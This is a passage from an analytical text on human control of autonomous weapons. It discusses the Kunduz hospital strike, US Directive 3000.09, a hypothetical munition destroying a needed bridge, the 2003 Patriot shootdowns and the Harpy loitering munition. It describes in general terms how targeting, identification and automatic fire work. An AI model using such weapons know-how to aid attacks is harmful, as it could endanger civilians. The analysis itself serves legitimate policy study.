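A *no-strike list* names places that forces may not attack, either because the law protects them or because an attack would damage relations with allies or local people. The hospital had been on the American list since October 2014. On 29 September 2015 MSF sent the hospital's coordinates to the international headquarters again, and by the night of the attack at least 35 people had received them by email. The ground commander acknowledged that he might have received them during the fighting.

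The no-strike list failed to affect the attack at several stages. Staff and lawyers reviewed the plan for Kunduz without consulting the list, because the approval process did not require them to. The crew took off early, so they missed their briefing and had no charts showing protected sites. An air operations officer emailed the hospital's location to the aircraft, but its data link failed before the message arrived. He did not check that the crew had received it, and nobody tried the radio.

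The crew could have asked for the list by radio, and headquarters could have checked the target if they had known where it was. But only the crew knew the position they were aiming at until 02:07, one minute before firing, when they sent it to headquarters. Nobody acknowledged it. In the theory's terms, someone in the organisation knew the relevant reason throughout, but the attack did not track it, since the crew would have behaved the same way if the compound really had been a Taliban post.

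### The duty to verify

The crew tried to confirm that the compound was the assessed target by comparing it with a description. On Sari's account, this confirmation is the last part of verification. Neither the commander nor the controller told the crew that the description came only from the Afghans. The controller also referred to the compound "that your sensor is on right now", which gave the impression that he could see the crew's video. The crew relied on him to know the target, and he and the commander relied on the crew to be looking at the right place.

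The crew had no need to hurry, because the gunship had recently refuelled and they could see that the convoy was safe. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan found that the crew had time to confirm the target through several commands, and that both the crew and the ground commander failed to distinguish civilians from combatants. The investigators also held that the two commanders should have presumed the compound to be civilian, since they had not identified it as a lawful target. In 2021, the United States declined to recognise this presumption as customary law.

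The hospital's markings do not excuse the failure. The building had two MSF flags on its roof but no red cross or red crescent, and the investigators thought such a symbol might have prevented the attack. But they also thought the crew should have wondered about a building that was brightly lit while a military aircraft circled overhead. A few days earlier, about half of the hospital's patients had been Taliban fighters, but wounded fighters receiving treatment are not lawful targets.

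### A weapon with the list in its software

An autonomous weapon in the gunship's place would probably not have hit the hospital, provided that somebody had loaded the no-strike list into its software. It would have compared each aim point with the list, which had included the hospital for almost a year, and would not have needed the email. But the gunship's own systems did not contain no-strike data for Kunduz, and an autonomous weapon could also take off without it.

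The weapon would also have needed an accurate position for its target. From the less accurate orbit, the gunship's sensor missed the intelligence compound by 329 metres, nearly the distance between that compound and the hospital. A similar error might have placed the hospital where the list had no entry. By the time the crew fired, their position for the target was accurate enough for headquarters to match it to the hospital. The check would therefore have to be made when the weapon first found the compound and again just before the attack.

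Even a perfect check against the no-strike list protects only the sites on it. MSF had reported four sites in Kunduz, but the three besides the hospital were not added until 23 October, almost three weeks after the attack. Most civilians live in ordinary houses, which such lists do not include.

If the software had excluded the hospital, the weapon might have attacked the intelligence compound about 400 metres away instead. That attack would also have been unjustified. CENTCOM describes the intelligence compound as insurgent-controlled, but the investigators found it unreasonable to believe that either compound was a lawful military objective, because nobody had identified a threat at either one.

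A weapon that chose its target by description could have repeated the crew's error more quickly. The hospital had the wall, several buildings, northern gate and T-shape in the description, so a program might have given it a high score within seconds. The crew's 68 minutes left time for someone to intervene, though nobody used it well. Stopping the attack could also have been harder. The gunship's data link failed, but the controller could still tell the crew by radio to cease fire. A weapon that depended on that link might have continued until it ran out of ammunition.

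Software could apply the rules of engagement better than the crew did, at least in this case. A program cannot easily judge hostile intent, but it could compare the convoy's position with that of the supposed attackers and hold fire if they were kilometres apart. The crew knew both positions but did not compare them.

### Lewis's argument and the value of doubt

Larry Lewis, an analyst at the American research organisation CNA, has studied civilian casualties and friendly fire in US operations. In *Redefining Human Control* (2018) he used such incidents to argue that a human decision to fire is not a reliable safeguard, because the person firing may be acting on earlier mistakes. He wants control across the whole targeting process. This is close to Ekelhof's distributed control, but Lewis starts from attacks that went wrong.

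Consulting the no-strike list during planning, or briefing the crew properly, might have saved the Kunduz hospital without any change to how the crew decided to fire. None of the controllers with the ground force had done the job on a deployment before. The special operations headquarters thought the Afghans were going to a prison in another part of the city, and had a drone watching the prison. By the end of October, the American and international commands had added the no-strike list to their planning process.

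One can reply that a human crew can at least doubt and ask. This crew did both repeatedly, asking about the compound, the gate, the word "soften", the rules, the building and the people. A program would ask such questions only if its designers had foreseen the need for them. The camera operator nearly prevented the attack because he noticed that a second building looked like a county prison, which a designer might not have thought of.

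But the crew put their questions to a man who could see less than they could. His answers made them more confident without giving them any independent evidence. If the navigator had asked headquarters what stood at the position they were aiming at, someone there could have looked it up. The crew's doubts were useful only if they raised them with someone who had better information, which supports Lewis's argument.

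His evidence is limited, though, because studies of incidents cover only attacks in which a crew's doubts failed to prevent harm. When doubts lead a crew to call off a bad attack, there are no casualties to investigate, so such studies probably underestimate how often a person at the last stage prevents harm.

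## Commander's intent in the US directive on autonomous weapons

At Kunduz, the gunship's crew received the ground commander's purpose but not its limits. An autonomous weapon has no crew to ask him what he meant, so someone must build his purpose into the weapon or the restrictions on its use. The US Department of Defense has required something like this since 2012 in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons.

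### The version in force

As of October 2026, the directive in force still seems to be the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the department's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version.

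A week after the order, Senator Gallego (2026) warned the defence secretary that an update with weaker safeguards would risk friendly fire and civilian harm. He was particularly worried about shorter testing and less room for commanders and operators to exercise judgement.

The Pentagon also approved a revision of its joint targeting manual in April without announcing it, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report. In the revised manual, the Pentagon anticipates systems in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it, whereas at present a human starts it. Only the 2018 edition is public.

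### The clauses and the layers they serve

The main requirements of the 2023 directive correspond to the layers of reasons roughly as follows.

| Requirement | Layer it serves | Who acts on it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Operator's intention; commander's plan | Designers, before there is any target |
| Complete engagements within a time, an area and other limits consistent with commander and operator intentions | Commander's plan | The weapon, during the attack |
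| If that is impossible, terminate the engagement or get more input from the operator | Operator's intention | The weapon and its operator, during the attack |
| Give trained operators clear displays and clear ways to switch functions on and off | Operator's intention | Designers first, then operators |
| Test the weapon realistically against an enemy who adapts | All layers, indirectly | Testers, before use and after changes |
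| Follow the law of war and the rules of engagement | Humanitarian law; rules of engagement | The people who authorise, direct or operate the weapon |
| Obtain the approval of three senior officials | Government policy | The officials, before development and again before fielding |

The directive sets out how the Pentagon may approve weapons that need no operator after activation. A general who chose the area, the hour and the type of target might have exercised all the human judgement it requires. People often misread this requirement. In 2021 a colonel in the Pentagon's counter-drone office said that the policy required him to have a human in the decision cycle to authorise an engagement. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a paper from the think tank CSIS, said he was "simply wrong". A defence official repeated the mistake in 2026,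 telling NOTUS for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive a human operator had always been in the loop.

The 2023 revision expanded the directive's clause about commanders' intentions. The 2012 text required only that weapons complete engagements in a timeframe consistent with those intentions. A weapon that completed an engagement on time but in the wrong place would have satisfied that clause, though it would have violated others. The 2023 text added the geographic area and "other relevant environmental and operational constraints". Both critics and defenders of the revision nevertheless played it down. Human Rights Watch (2023) considered the directive inadequate and said that it did not radically change the old policy. Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official who worked on it, told Breaking Defense that the approval requirements were the same.

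Under the 2023 revision, testing and training were also to provide only "sufficient confidence" that weapons met these requirements, whereas in 2012 they were to "ensure" it. The new wording is more realistic, since nobody can test the software in every situation, but someone has to decide how much confidence is sufficient.

The clause on the law and the rules of engagement applies to people. The weapon need not recognise a hospital or detect a change in the rules, provided that the people who use it account for these things. This fits Roorda's view that the law regulates what people bring about with a weapon. But it also means that the law and the rules of engagement can affect an attack only while people can still control the weapon, unless its designers have done more than the clause requires.

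The senior review comes earlier still, when two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs decide whether a type of weapon may exist and what it is for. They must review it again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from what they approved. If a weapon was approved for the desert, a commander who wanted to use it in a city might therefore have to wait for a new review. Some weapons are exempt, notably operator-supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, so long as they engage objects rather than people. The 2012 text also let the deputy secretary waive most of the review in urgent cases. Congress has since legislated on waiver notifications, as AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* records.

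No clause in the directive requires a weapon to respond when the political aim of a war changes. If the government accepts a settlement, the weapon has to receive a new plan, a new rule or an order to stop.

### What a subordinate does with an intent

Armies have long had to give orders to people who will be out of contact when the plan fails. They do this through *mission command*, in which a commander states what to achieve and why, and leaves subordinates to decide how. The approach owes much to nineteenth-century Prussian practice.

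An order of this kind contains a task and a purpose, often joined by the words "in order to". The commander's intent relates both to the aim of the whole operation. The US Army expects its soldiers to understand the intent of the commander two levels above them, so a company that loses contact with its battalion still knows what the brigade is trying to do.

A subordinate may depart from a task that no longer serves the purpose, but only when there is no time or no means to ask. The subordinate must also stay within the law and the rules of engagement, whatever the purpose.

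In a famous example from the Battle of Midway in June 1942, Clarence McClusky led the dive bombers of the American carrier *Enterprise* to where he expected the Japanese fleet and found empty sea. He could not radio his ship for new orders and was running low on fuel, but he kept searching and found the carriers, and his pilots fatally damaged two of them. John Waldron, who led a torpedo squadron from the *Hornet*, had left his group that morning because he thought its commander was flying the wrong way. He found the enemy too, but he had no fighters to protect him, and the Japanese shot down all his aircraft.

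The directive would not allow an autonomous weapon to do what McClusky did. If the weapon reached the limit of its area or time without completing the engagement, it would have to terminate the engagement or ask for input, and without a radio link it could only terminate. This is probably the right rule. An admiral can trust a squadron leader's initiative because he knows how the navy trained him, and the squadron leader will have to answer for searching in the wrong place.

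### A bridge that friendly forces now need

A weapon can also stay within all its limits and still defeat its commander's purpose. Suppose a division is defending a town south of a river while an enemy brigade approaches from the north. The order is to destroy any crossing near the town by six in the morning, to stop the brigade from reaching the town. In the commander's intent, the end state is that the enemy is held on the north bank and the division is strong enough to counter-attack.

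At two o'clock the staff launch an autonomous munition to search three kilometres of river and destroy any bridge or pontoon that vehicles could use. At four, a friendly battalion still north of the river loses its crossing upstream and turns towards the main bridge. By then the enemy has jammed the munition's radio link.

An engineer lieutenant with explosives under the bridge would see the battalion coming, hold the charge and try to reach headquarters. If the last vehicles were still crossing at six, she would miss her deadline and blow up the bridge once they were across. The munition finds the bridge at twenty to five and destroys it, leaving the battalion stranded on the enemy's side.

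The munition met every requirement in the directive. It attacked at a permitted time, in the permitted area, and hit the kind of target it was meant to hit. The bridge was a military objective, and the rules of engagement allowed the attack. A weapon must terminate an engagement or ask for operator input only if it cannot complete the engagement within its limits. This safeguard did not apply because the munition could stay within its limits, even though the attack no longer served any purpose.

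Losing the radio link would not have stopped the weapon either. The Department of Defense's 2012 directive had a rule for lost communications, but it covered only semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms. If communications were lost, these weapons were not to attack targets that no operator had selected. The corresponding paragraph of the 2023 directive omits this rule.

A defender of the directive could reply that "operational constraints" may include one about friendly troops. The staff could have programmed the munition to hold fire if it detected identification signals from friendly vehicles within five kilometres. That rule would have saved the battalion, but it would not have helped if the enemy brigade had turned back at three, or if the commander had decided to use the bridge for his own attack at dawn. Nor would it have helped if the enemy had finished a pontoon just outside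 the three kilometres, so that destroying the bridge achieved nothing. Each of these changes needs its own rule, and the staff can write rules only for the changes they think of. The lieutenant doesn't need these rules because she knows why the commander wanted the bridge destroyed.

Limits of time and area define when and where a commander will accept an attack, but they do not include his reason for wanting it. They are still useful because they restrict how much the situation can change from the one he knew. A battalion is much less likely to lose its crossing during a ten-minute search than during a four-hour one.

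Armies have a planning tool that comes closer to the purpose. Staffs list the *commander's critical information requirements*, the facts that would make the commander reconsider a decision. Here, the list would obviously include friendly troops stranded north of the river. The staff could have programmed the munition to abort if headquarters reported any of these facts, or if twenty minutes passed without a fresh confirmation of the order. The jamming would then have saved the battalion by blocking that confirmation, but the enemy could also have used jamming to protect any bridge easily.

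Knowing the purpose does not always settle what to do, even for people. At the Sittang river in Burma in February 1942, British officers blew up a bridge to keep the Japanese from using it on their way to Rangoon, while most of the British division was still on the far bank. Destroying the bridge would delay the Japanese, but the British also needed that division to keep delaying them, and people still argue about whether the officers were right.

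### The British definition

For several years the United Kingdom reserved the word "autonomous" for machines that could do roughly what the lieutenant does. Its military doctrine, in 2011 and again in 2017, described an autonomous system as capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction. The system would use that understanding and its perception of its surroundings to choose a course of action that brought about the desired state, without depending on human oversight. By this standard, the munition over the river is automated, not autonomous.

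In 2018 a House of Lords committee objected that the definition was out of step with those of other governments. It was so demanding that a government could promise never to build autonomous weapons, in this sense, and still build ones that chose their own targets. But the definition at least identifies what the limits in the American directive leave out.

Such machines looked remote in 2011. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, written after the White House had ordered the update to the directive, anticipates weapons that take a goal and work out for themselves how to reach it, including how to find and strike the target. It says that nobody has yet fielded a weapon that does all of this, and that Russia has come closest. It also argues that the directive should cover the software that assigns targets to many drones at once, because the decision to strike is moving there. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's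 Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, also calls for updated definitions. If the decision to strike does move into this software, a commander will convey his intent by giving the software a goal, and it will assign the drones their tasks, much as a subordinate commander would.

A program that can read an order and explain its purpose might well infer that the bridge should stand for another hour, but someone still has to decide how far the program may depart from the order. A cautious army could let it depart only by holding fire or requesting instructions, and never by attacking something the order did not cover. This rule would have saved the battalion without allowing a machine to search for targets as McClusky did. It would not always be safe, though, because holding fire at the Sittang might have given the Japanese the bridge.

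### Intending what one cannot foresee

American diplomats in Geneva have argued that "control" is the wrong focus, and that machines should help carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. A 2018 US paper pointed out that a person could control every function of a weapon and still exercise little judgement, if they approved its recommendations by reflex. Less control can also serve an operator's intentions better. For example, some F-16s have a system that takes over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, as the pilot would want.

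This comes close to the theory of tracking, which also holds that automation can improve control. The main difference is that the theory counts the reasons of lawmakers as well as those of the people giving orders. A weapon that perfectly carried out a vengeful commander's wishes would satisfy the American formula for machines, so the formula depends on the directive's separate clause about the law.

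It also faces the more basic objection that a commander cannot intend what he cannot foresee. If the munition destroys a pontoon that nobody knew about, he did in one sense intend to destroy it, just as someone who sets a mousetrap intends to catch whichever mouse comes. She does not intend to catch a child's finger, though she may be to blame if there is a toddler in the house. So a commander need not foresee every target, but he does need a fair idea of what his weapon might attack and in what circumstances.

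Testing is the directive's main answer to the objection. If a weapon functions as anticipated, its commander can know roughly what it will do, but testing helps him less in predicting the course of the battle. In the example, the munition behaved exactly as anticipated. The commander intended to destroy the bridge, but not to strand his battalion. Carrying out a commander's intention is a poor guide when, without his knowledge, that intention no longer serves his purpose.

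*Command Responsibility* (Miller 2021) models meaningful human control on a body of law that does not depend on intention. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, commanders can be guilty of crimes committed by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known that the forces were committing or about to commit those crimes, and failed to take the necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. Applied to a weapon, this standard would require a commander to learn what the weapon is likely to do, keep some power to restrain it, and act on warnings.

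The model works well for the toddler and the mousetrap, because people can be responsible for what they should have foreseen. But a weapon cannot commit a crime or learn from punishment, so the law can apply only by analogy. And if nobody could have foreseen an outcome, it cannot be said that anyone should have known about it. One could reply that the commander was at fault for launching a weapon he could not predict. That standard is stricter than the one the law sets for commanding soldiers, whom commanders also cannot fully predict. The stricter standard seems fair, because a soldier who commits a crime can be held personally responsible, whereas only the people who made and launched a weapon can answer for what it does.

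In a chapter also called *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes *advance control directives* for autonomous systems, modelled on the advance care directives that patients sign to tell doctors how to treat them if they become unable to decide. People would decide beforehand, with time to deliberate, what a system may do in situations that will develop too fast for them, or too slowly for anyone to stay attentive. They would take responsibility for the system's actions on that basis.

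For the munition, this document would contain the rule about friendly vehicles and the twenty-minute confirmation. It would help with tracing by showing who had understood and accepted the risks. Writing it would also lead the staff to consider more possibilities than they might in the middle of a battle.

A commander's written directive cannot cover situations that its drafters did not foresee. Advance medical directives have the same problem, so patients often name a relative or friend to decide for them when the document does not fit. A commander could appoint an officer to speak for him, but that officer would need a working link to the weapon. The two kinds of directive also differ morally, because the patient accepts risks to herself, while the commander accepts them mostly on behalf of other people, including civilians who have no say in the document.

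If control lies in the whole chain of command, as the 2026 proposal for "meaningful human command" suggests, no single person has to foresee everything. In an attack on a bridge, testers know how the weapon fails, intelligence officers know who lives nearby, and the commander knows why he wants the bridge destroyed. But their knowledge must reach whoever can still stop the attack, which did not happen at Kunduz.

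The word "command" also suggests more than a simple weapon can provide. Mission command is a way of coping with what a commander cannot foresee. He does not know that a battalion will come back over the wrong bridge, so he relies on a lieutenant who will be there and understands what he wants. Once the munition has lost its link, he has no such person to rely on. "Command" describes the decisions up to the launch quite well, but after that it fits only if a person can still reach the weapon, or if the weapon has something like the understanding in the British definition.

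## Rules of engagement and the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

A commander's intent leaves subordinates room for judgement, and rules of engagement limit how they use it. Many of the rules state plainly who may fire at what, where and when, so they look easier to program than an intent. But during the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air defence units shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen. In the British case, the crew had followed the rules and the software had applied its criteria correctly.

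### How staffs write the rules

Rules of engagement combine political guidance, legal limits and the practical needs of an operation. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) describes one process for writing them, in which operations officers lead the drafting while planning the operation, with help from legal and policy advisers. National authorities or a body such as the UN then approve the rules, and commanders who find them unclear or insufficient must ask for a change. For American forces, the *Operational Law Handbook 2020* (2020) lists three purposes: to pass on guidance from the president, the defence secretary and commanders, to control the change from peacetime to combat, and to help with planning.

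Much of the Sanremo handbook is a menu of rules, with blanks for details such as a range, a type of weapon or a nationality. The authorities can also reserve a rule, so that troops may not use it until a particular commander approves, for a single case or for a set time and area.

The rules can be stricter than the law for political reasons. Suppose a commander wants to bomb a large ammunition depot and expects the attack to kill a civilian night watchman. Proportionality would probably allow the attack. But Cole and colleagues note that some governments set the acceptable level of civilian harm below the legal limit. If this commander's government forbids any attack that is likely to kill a civilian, he has to wait until the watchman goes home or ask for an exception.

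Drafters must also decide what happens when no rule covers a case. The Sanremo handbook is restrictive, so commanders must assume they have no authority beyond self-defence. The 2005 American *standing rules of engagement*, released with many passages removed (Department of Defense, 2023), are permissive, so commanders may use any lawful weapon or tactic unless a rule restricts it or reserves it for higher approval. This choice matters more for a program than for soldiers, who can notice a gap in their rules and ask about it.

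### Identification and self-defence

In war, the authorities may declare an enemy force hostile. Troops can then attack it without waiting for threatening behaviour, but they normally need *positive identification* first, which American forces usually define as reasonable certainty that the target is a legitimate military one. Air defence units also have a *weapons control status*, which determines how they treat unidentified aircraft. Under "weapons free" they may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly, and under "weapons tight" only at what they have identified as hostile. Under "weapons hold" they may fire only in self-defence or on a specific order. A friendly aircraft that cannot identify itself is in much more danger under "free" than under "tight".

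The right of self-defence applies under every status. Under the American standing rules, unit commanders always have the right and duty to defend their units against a *hostile act*, such as an attack, or demonstrated *hostile intent*, the threat of an imminent hostile act. "Imminent" does not necessarily mean immediate, and commanders must judge imminence from all the facts they know at the time. The rules give examples of threatening behaviour but state that no list of actions will define hostile intent in all cases.

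Before firing at something in the air in self-defence, American forces should consider whether it is hard to identify and whether civilian aircraft are present. They should also consider whether its crew may be lost, in distress, defecting or the victims of a hijacking. (This comes from the 2005 edition, which replaced the one in force during the invasion.)

### The loss of the Tornado

A Patriot battery tracks objects with radar, classifies them by computer and fires interceptor missiles at them. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each engagement, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had studied the system for the US Army since the late 1970s, traces the automatic mode to an older system called Safeguard, which was designed to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot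 works lower down, where many more objects can be mistaken for a missile.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in Iraq. The batteries were there to stop ballistic missiles and had no assigned role against aircraft. But they could defend themselves against *anti-radiation missiles*, which home in on radar transmissions.

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, an RAF Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew's screen showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an electronic "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query and got no reply. The crew fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator instantly.

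The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF's inquiry, which found that the Patriot crew had complied with their self-defence rules. US Central Command agreed and found no negligence, and nobody faced charges or discipline, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

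The RAF inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that did not trigger a warning in the cockpit. Procedures existed for aircraft without IFF, but the crew could use them only if they knew about the fault. Coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted identification code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's equipment.

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery had to radio its headquarters through a neighbouring one. The inquiry called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery, which still had human operators, was working apart from its headquarters.

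### From a rule to a symbol on a screen

The permission to fire at missiles that threatened the battery led to the Tornado's destruction in six steps.

1. Commanders wanted the battery to survive so that it could protect ground troops from ballistic missiles.
2. The rules of engagement therefore allowed it to fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence.
3. Software needs something it can measure, so programmers described how such missiles fly, drawing on the many types available worldwide.
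4. The computer compared objects in the air with this description. An analysis on The Cove, an Australian Army website, mentions speed, range, altitude and angle of descent, and the lack of an IFF reply also counted.
5. The Tornado began its descent without a working IFF and met the criteria, so the computer displayed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile.
6. The crew saw the symbol, had no IFF reply and fired.

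The reason for the rule was lost at the third step, when "missiles that threaten the battery" became "objects that fly like an anti-radiation missile from anywhere in the world". The RAF inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have. It also found that the rules of engagement were not robust enough to prevent the crew from firing at a friendly aircraft that the system had misclassified.

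If the Tornado's IFF had worked, the battery would not have fired, though the aircraft would have been just as harmless. In the theory's terms, the attack tracked whether a transponder was working rather than any danger to the battery, much as the image classifier relied on snow to recognise wolves.

An IFF reply can show that an aircraft is friendly, but an aircraft that doesn't reply isn't necessarily hostile. The Defense Science Board found that encrypted IFF had performed very poorly in Iraq, as it had in many exercises. Checking for a reply also gave the crew little protection against a classification error, because the lack of a reply was already one of the criteria for classifying a target as a missile.

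The computer's classification of the Tornado as a missile also implied hostile intent. An aircraft flying towards a battery may be attacking, lost or about to land, but an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery is attacking it. The crew therefore had no reason to ask the questions that they should have asked about an aircraft.

Friendly aircraft also vastly outnumbered enemy missiles. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, while the Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. The two mistaken shootdowns of friendly aircraft amount to roughly one in 20,000 sorties, but almost one in five of the eleven engagements Hawley counts. When real targets are this rare, a large share of even a very accurate classifier's alarms can be false.

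In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, the physicist Theodore Postol argued that there was no reason to fire at any aeroplane because the Iraqi air force was grounded. The grounding also made an anti-radiation missile less likely, since aircraft usually launch them. Nobody could be sure in the first days of the war that Iraqi aircraft would stay grounded, but the crew had good reason to want more evidence than a symbol.

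Another Patriot criterion, where a missile was predicted to land, was much closer to its purpose. A Central Command spokeswoman said in Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* that the batteries held fire on six Iraqi missiles because of their predicted points of impact. A ballistic missile's path largely determines where it will land, and so whether it threatens anything worth defending. Speed and angle of descent are much weaker evidence that an object is dangerous.

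### A minute to object

The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire at the Tornado. The RAF inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft when its flight path changed. So the crew could have prevented the attack, and they may even have had enough time to do so.

But nothing prompted the Patriot crews to wait. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised recognising generic threats, but not false alarms or the particular threats from Iraq. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that, according to an Army briefing, Patriot officers had focused mainly on ballistic missiles for twelve years and had lost some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft.

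Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that someone "in the loop" may still lack control because they lack information or options. This crew could have held fire, but its only information came from the computer. A headquarters with a fuller picture of the airspace might have recognised a friendly jet on its way home. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* lists ignorance of the system, excessive trust in it and poor awareness of the surroundings as ways control can fail, and all three seem to have played some part here. Hawley says that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated.

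Crews have good reason to fire quickly, since they may die if they hesitate and the missile is real. The Defense Science Board accepted that heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic system, and Hawley agrees that people could not cope with a mass attack if they had to control every shot. The Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the nine did any damage.

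Giving the crew a minute to object therefore adds responsiveness only if they might have information that the computer lacks and have learned that the computer can be wrong. Otherwise they will almost always confirm what it shows them.

### The order to make the launchers ready

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders had Patriot units keep their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley thinks the commanders wanted a second look before each engagement.

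On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*. By Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference caused the Patriot system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. At battalion headquarters, the tactical director ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready". He meant only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker, found White's aircraft and destroyed it.

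Here, the system failed to respond to the most proximal reason, the director's intention to get ready without firing yet, rather than to the purpose of a general rule, as in the Tornado's case. A gun crew given the same order would have loaded and waited for the next one. The commanders had added a human decision, but the person who made it did not know or did not remember what the machine would do as a result.

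An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight and says that the crews in both incidents did what they were trained to do. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, by contrast, reports that a military investigation found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, though the published summary gave no details. Both accounts could be true if the crews had been trained in habits that differed from the written procedures.

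### Rules that software can apply

Software can apply some rules of engagement fairly directly, but even simple criteria can fail.

| Rule | Possible machine criterion | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fire only inside this zone | The target's measured position | The sensor is wrong by a few hundred metres, as at Kunduz |
| Fire only between these hours | A clock | A truce starts early and nobody updates the weapon |
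| Fire only at ballistic missiles | Speed and path | Interference creates a false track |
| Fire only with headquarters' approval | A lock that headquarters can open | An officer opens it without meaning to approve an attack |
| Fire at anything that shows hostile intent | A list of warning signs | The signs have an innocent explanation |

Rules about zones, hours and approvals are the easiest to program because they specify what to check. For target types, someone has to choose measurable features that distinguish the right objects from everything else in the area. Hostile intent requires interpretation, and according to the American standing rules, no list can fully define it. Carswell points out in *Converting treaties into tactics on military operations* that even translating treaty law into rules of engagement is difficult. Turning those rules into software requires a second translation,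 usually by people who did not write them.

One can reasonably reply that soldiers also rely on lists of warning signs, and that a program could weigh far more evidence in a minute than a frightened crew. Fairly simple software might have spared the Tornado if it had had data on which coalition aircraft were returning and by what route. But somebody would have had to see the need for that information and get it to the battery, which did not even have its own data link to headquarters.

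Limits on zones and hours can rule out an attack, but nobody would treat a target's presence in the zone as sufficient reason to fire. The Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were sufficient in practice, because the crew had learned to fire when an object met them. Designers could require further evidence, such as confirmation from a second sensor. For an air defence battery, though, waiting for that evidence could also lead to deaths.

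### Changes after the shootdowns

After White's death, the US Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, stopped them from firing on their own initiative and required specific authorisation for every engagement. According to Hawley, this applied even in self-defence, which is hard to reconcile with the standing rules' guarantee that unit commanders always keep that right. The change reduced the risk to friendly aircraft, but there is often too little time to obtain permission before a ballistic missile lands. Hawley says the decision in effect took Patriot out of the fight. No more ballistic missiles came. Similar restrictions were still in place when he wrote in 2017.

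The British changes mainly concerned identification and planning. The RAF commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off and a cockpit warning on the Tornado for every kind of IFF failure. The inquiry called for closer coordination over the use of airspace because the return procedures had not accounted for where the Patriot batteries were. By May 2004, the Ministry of Defence was carrying out these recommendations. In the United States, the Defense Science Board called for repairs to the encrypted IFF, safe return corridors for aircraft and more operator control over Patriot.

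The US Army added oversight of engagement decisions, and its instructors began to train crews on incidents like those of 2003 and teach them how to question the system's classifications. Hawley thought the most important change was that the Army now accepted that the system could be wrong. But training was not much longer, and the Army still moved people out of operator jobs before they were fully proficient. Similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script.

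## Proportionality fixed in advance for a radar-hunting munition

The Patriot crews could at least look at a screen before each shot. A Harpy-type loitering munition can search for hours after launch and then attack without anyone's approval. Its crew can set the area and the type of target beforehand, but proportionality depends on who is near the target when the munition dives, which the crew cannot know in advance.

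### How a Harpy finds a radar

A *loitering munition* is a small uncrewed aircraft with a built-in warhead. It circles over an area until it finds a target, and it is destroyed in the attack. Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) built the Harpy to attack the radars that air defence units use to find aircraft and guide missiles. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) dates the Harpy's development to the 1980s and 1990s. Its companion, *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2023), gives the Harpy's weight as 114 kilograms and lists Israel, China, India, South Korea and Turkey as users.

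An attack goes roughly like this:

1. Before launch, operators program a loitering area and the radar frequency bands that the munition should look for.
2. The munition leaves a canister on a truck or ship and flies to the area by itself.
3. It circles there while a radio-frequency seeker, its only sensor, searches for a matching signal. It can stay in the air for up to nine hours.
4. When the seeker finds a match, the munition homes in on the source and dives onto it. No operator has to approve the target.
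5. If the radar switches off in time, the munition can break off and go back to circling.

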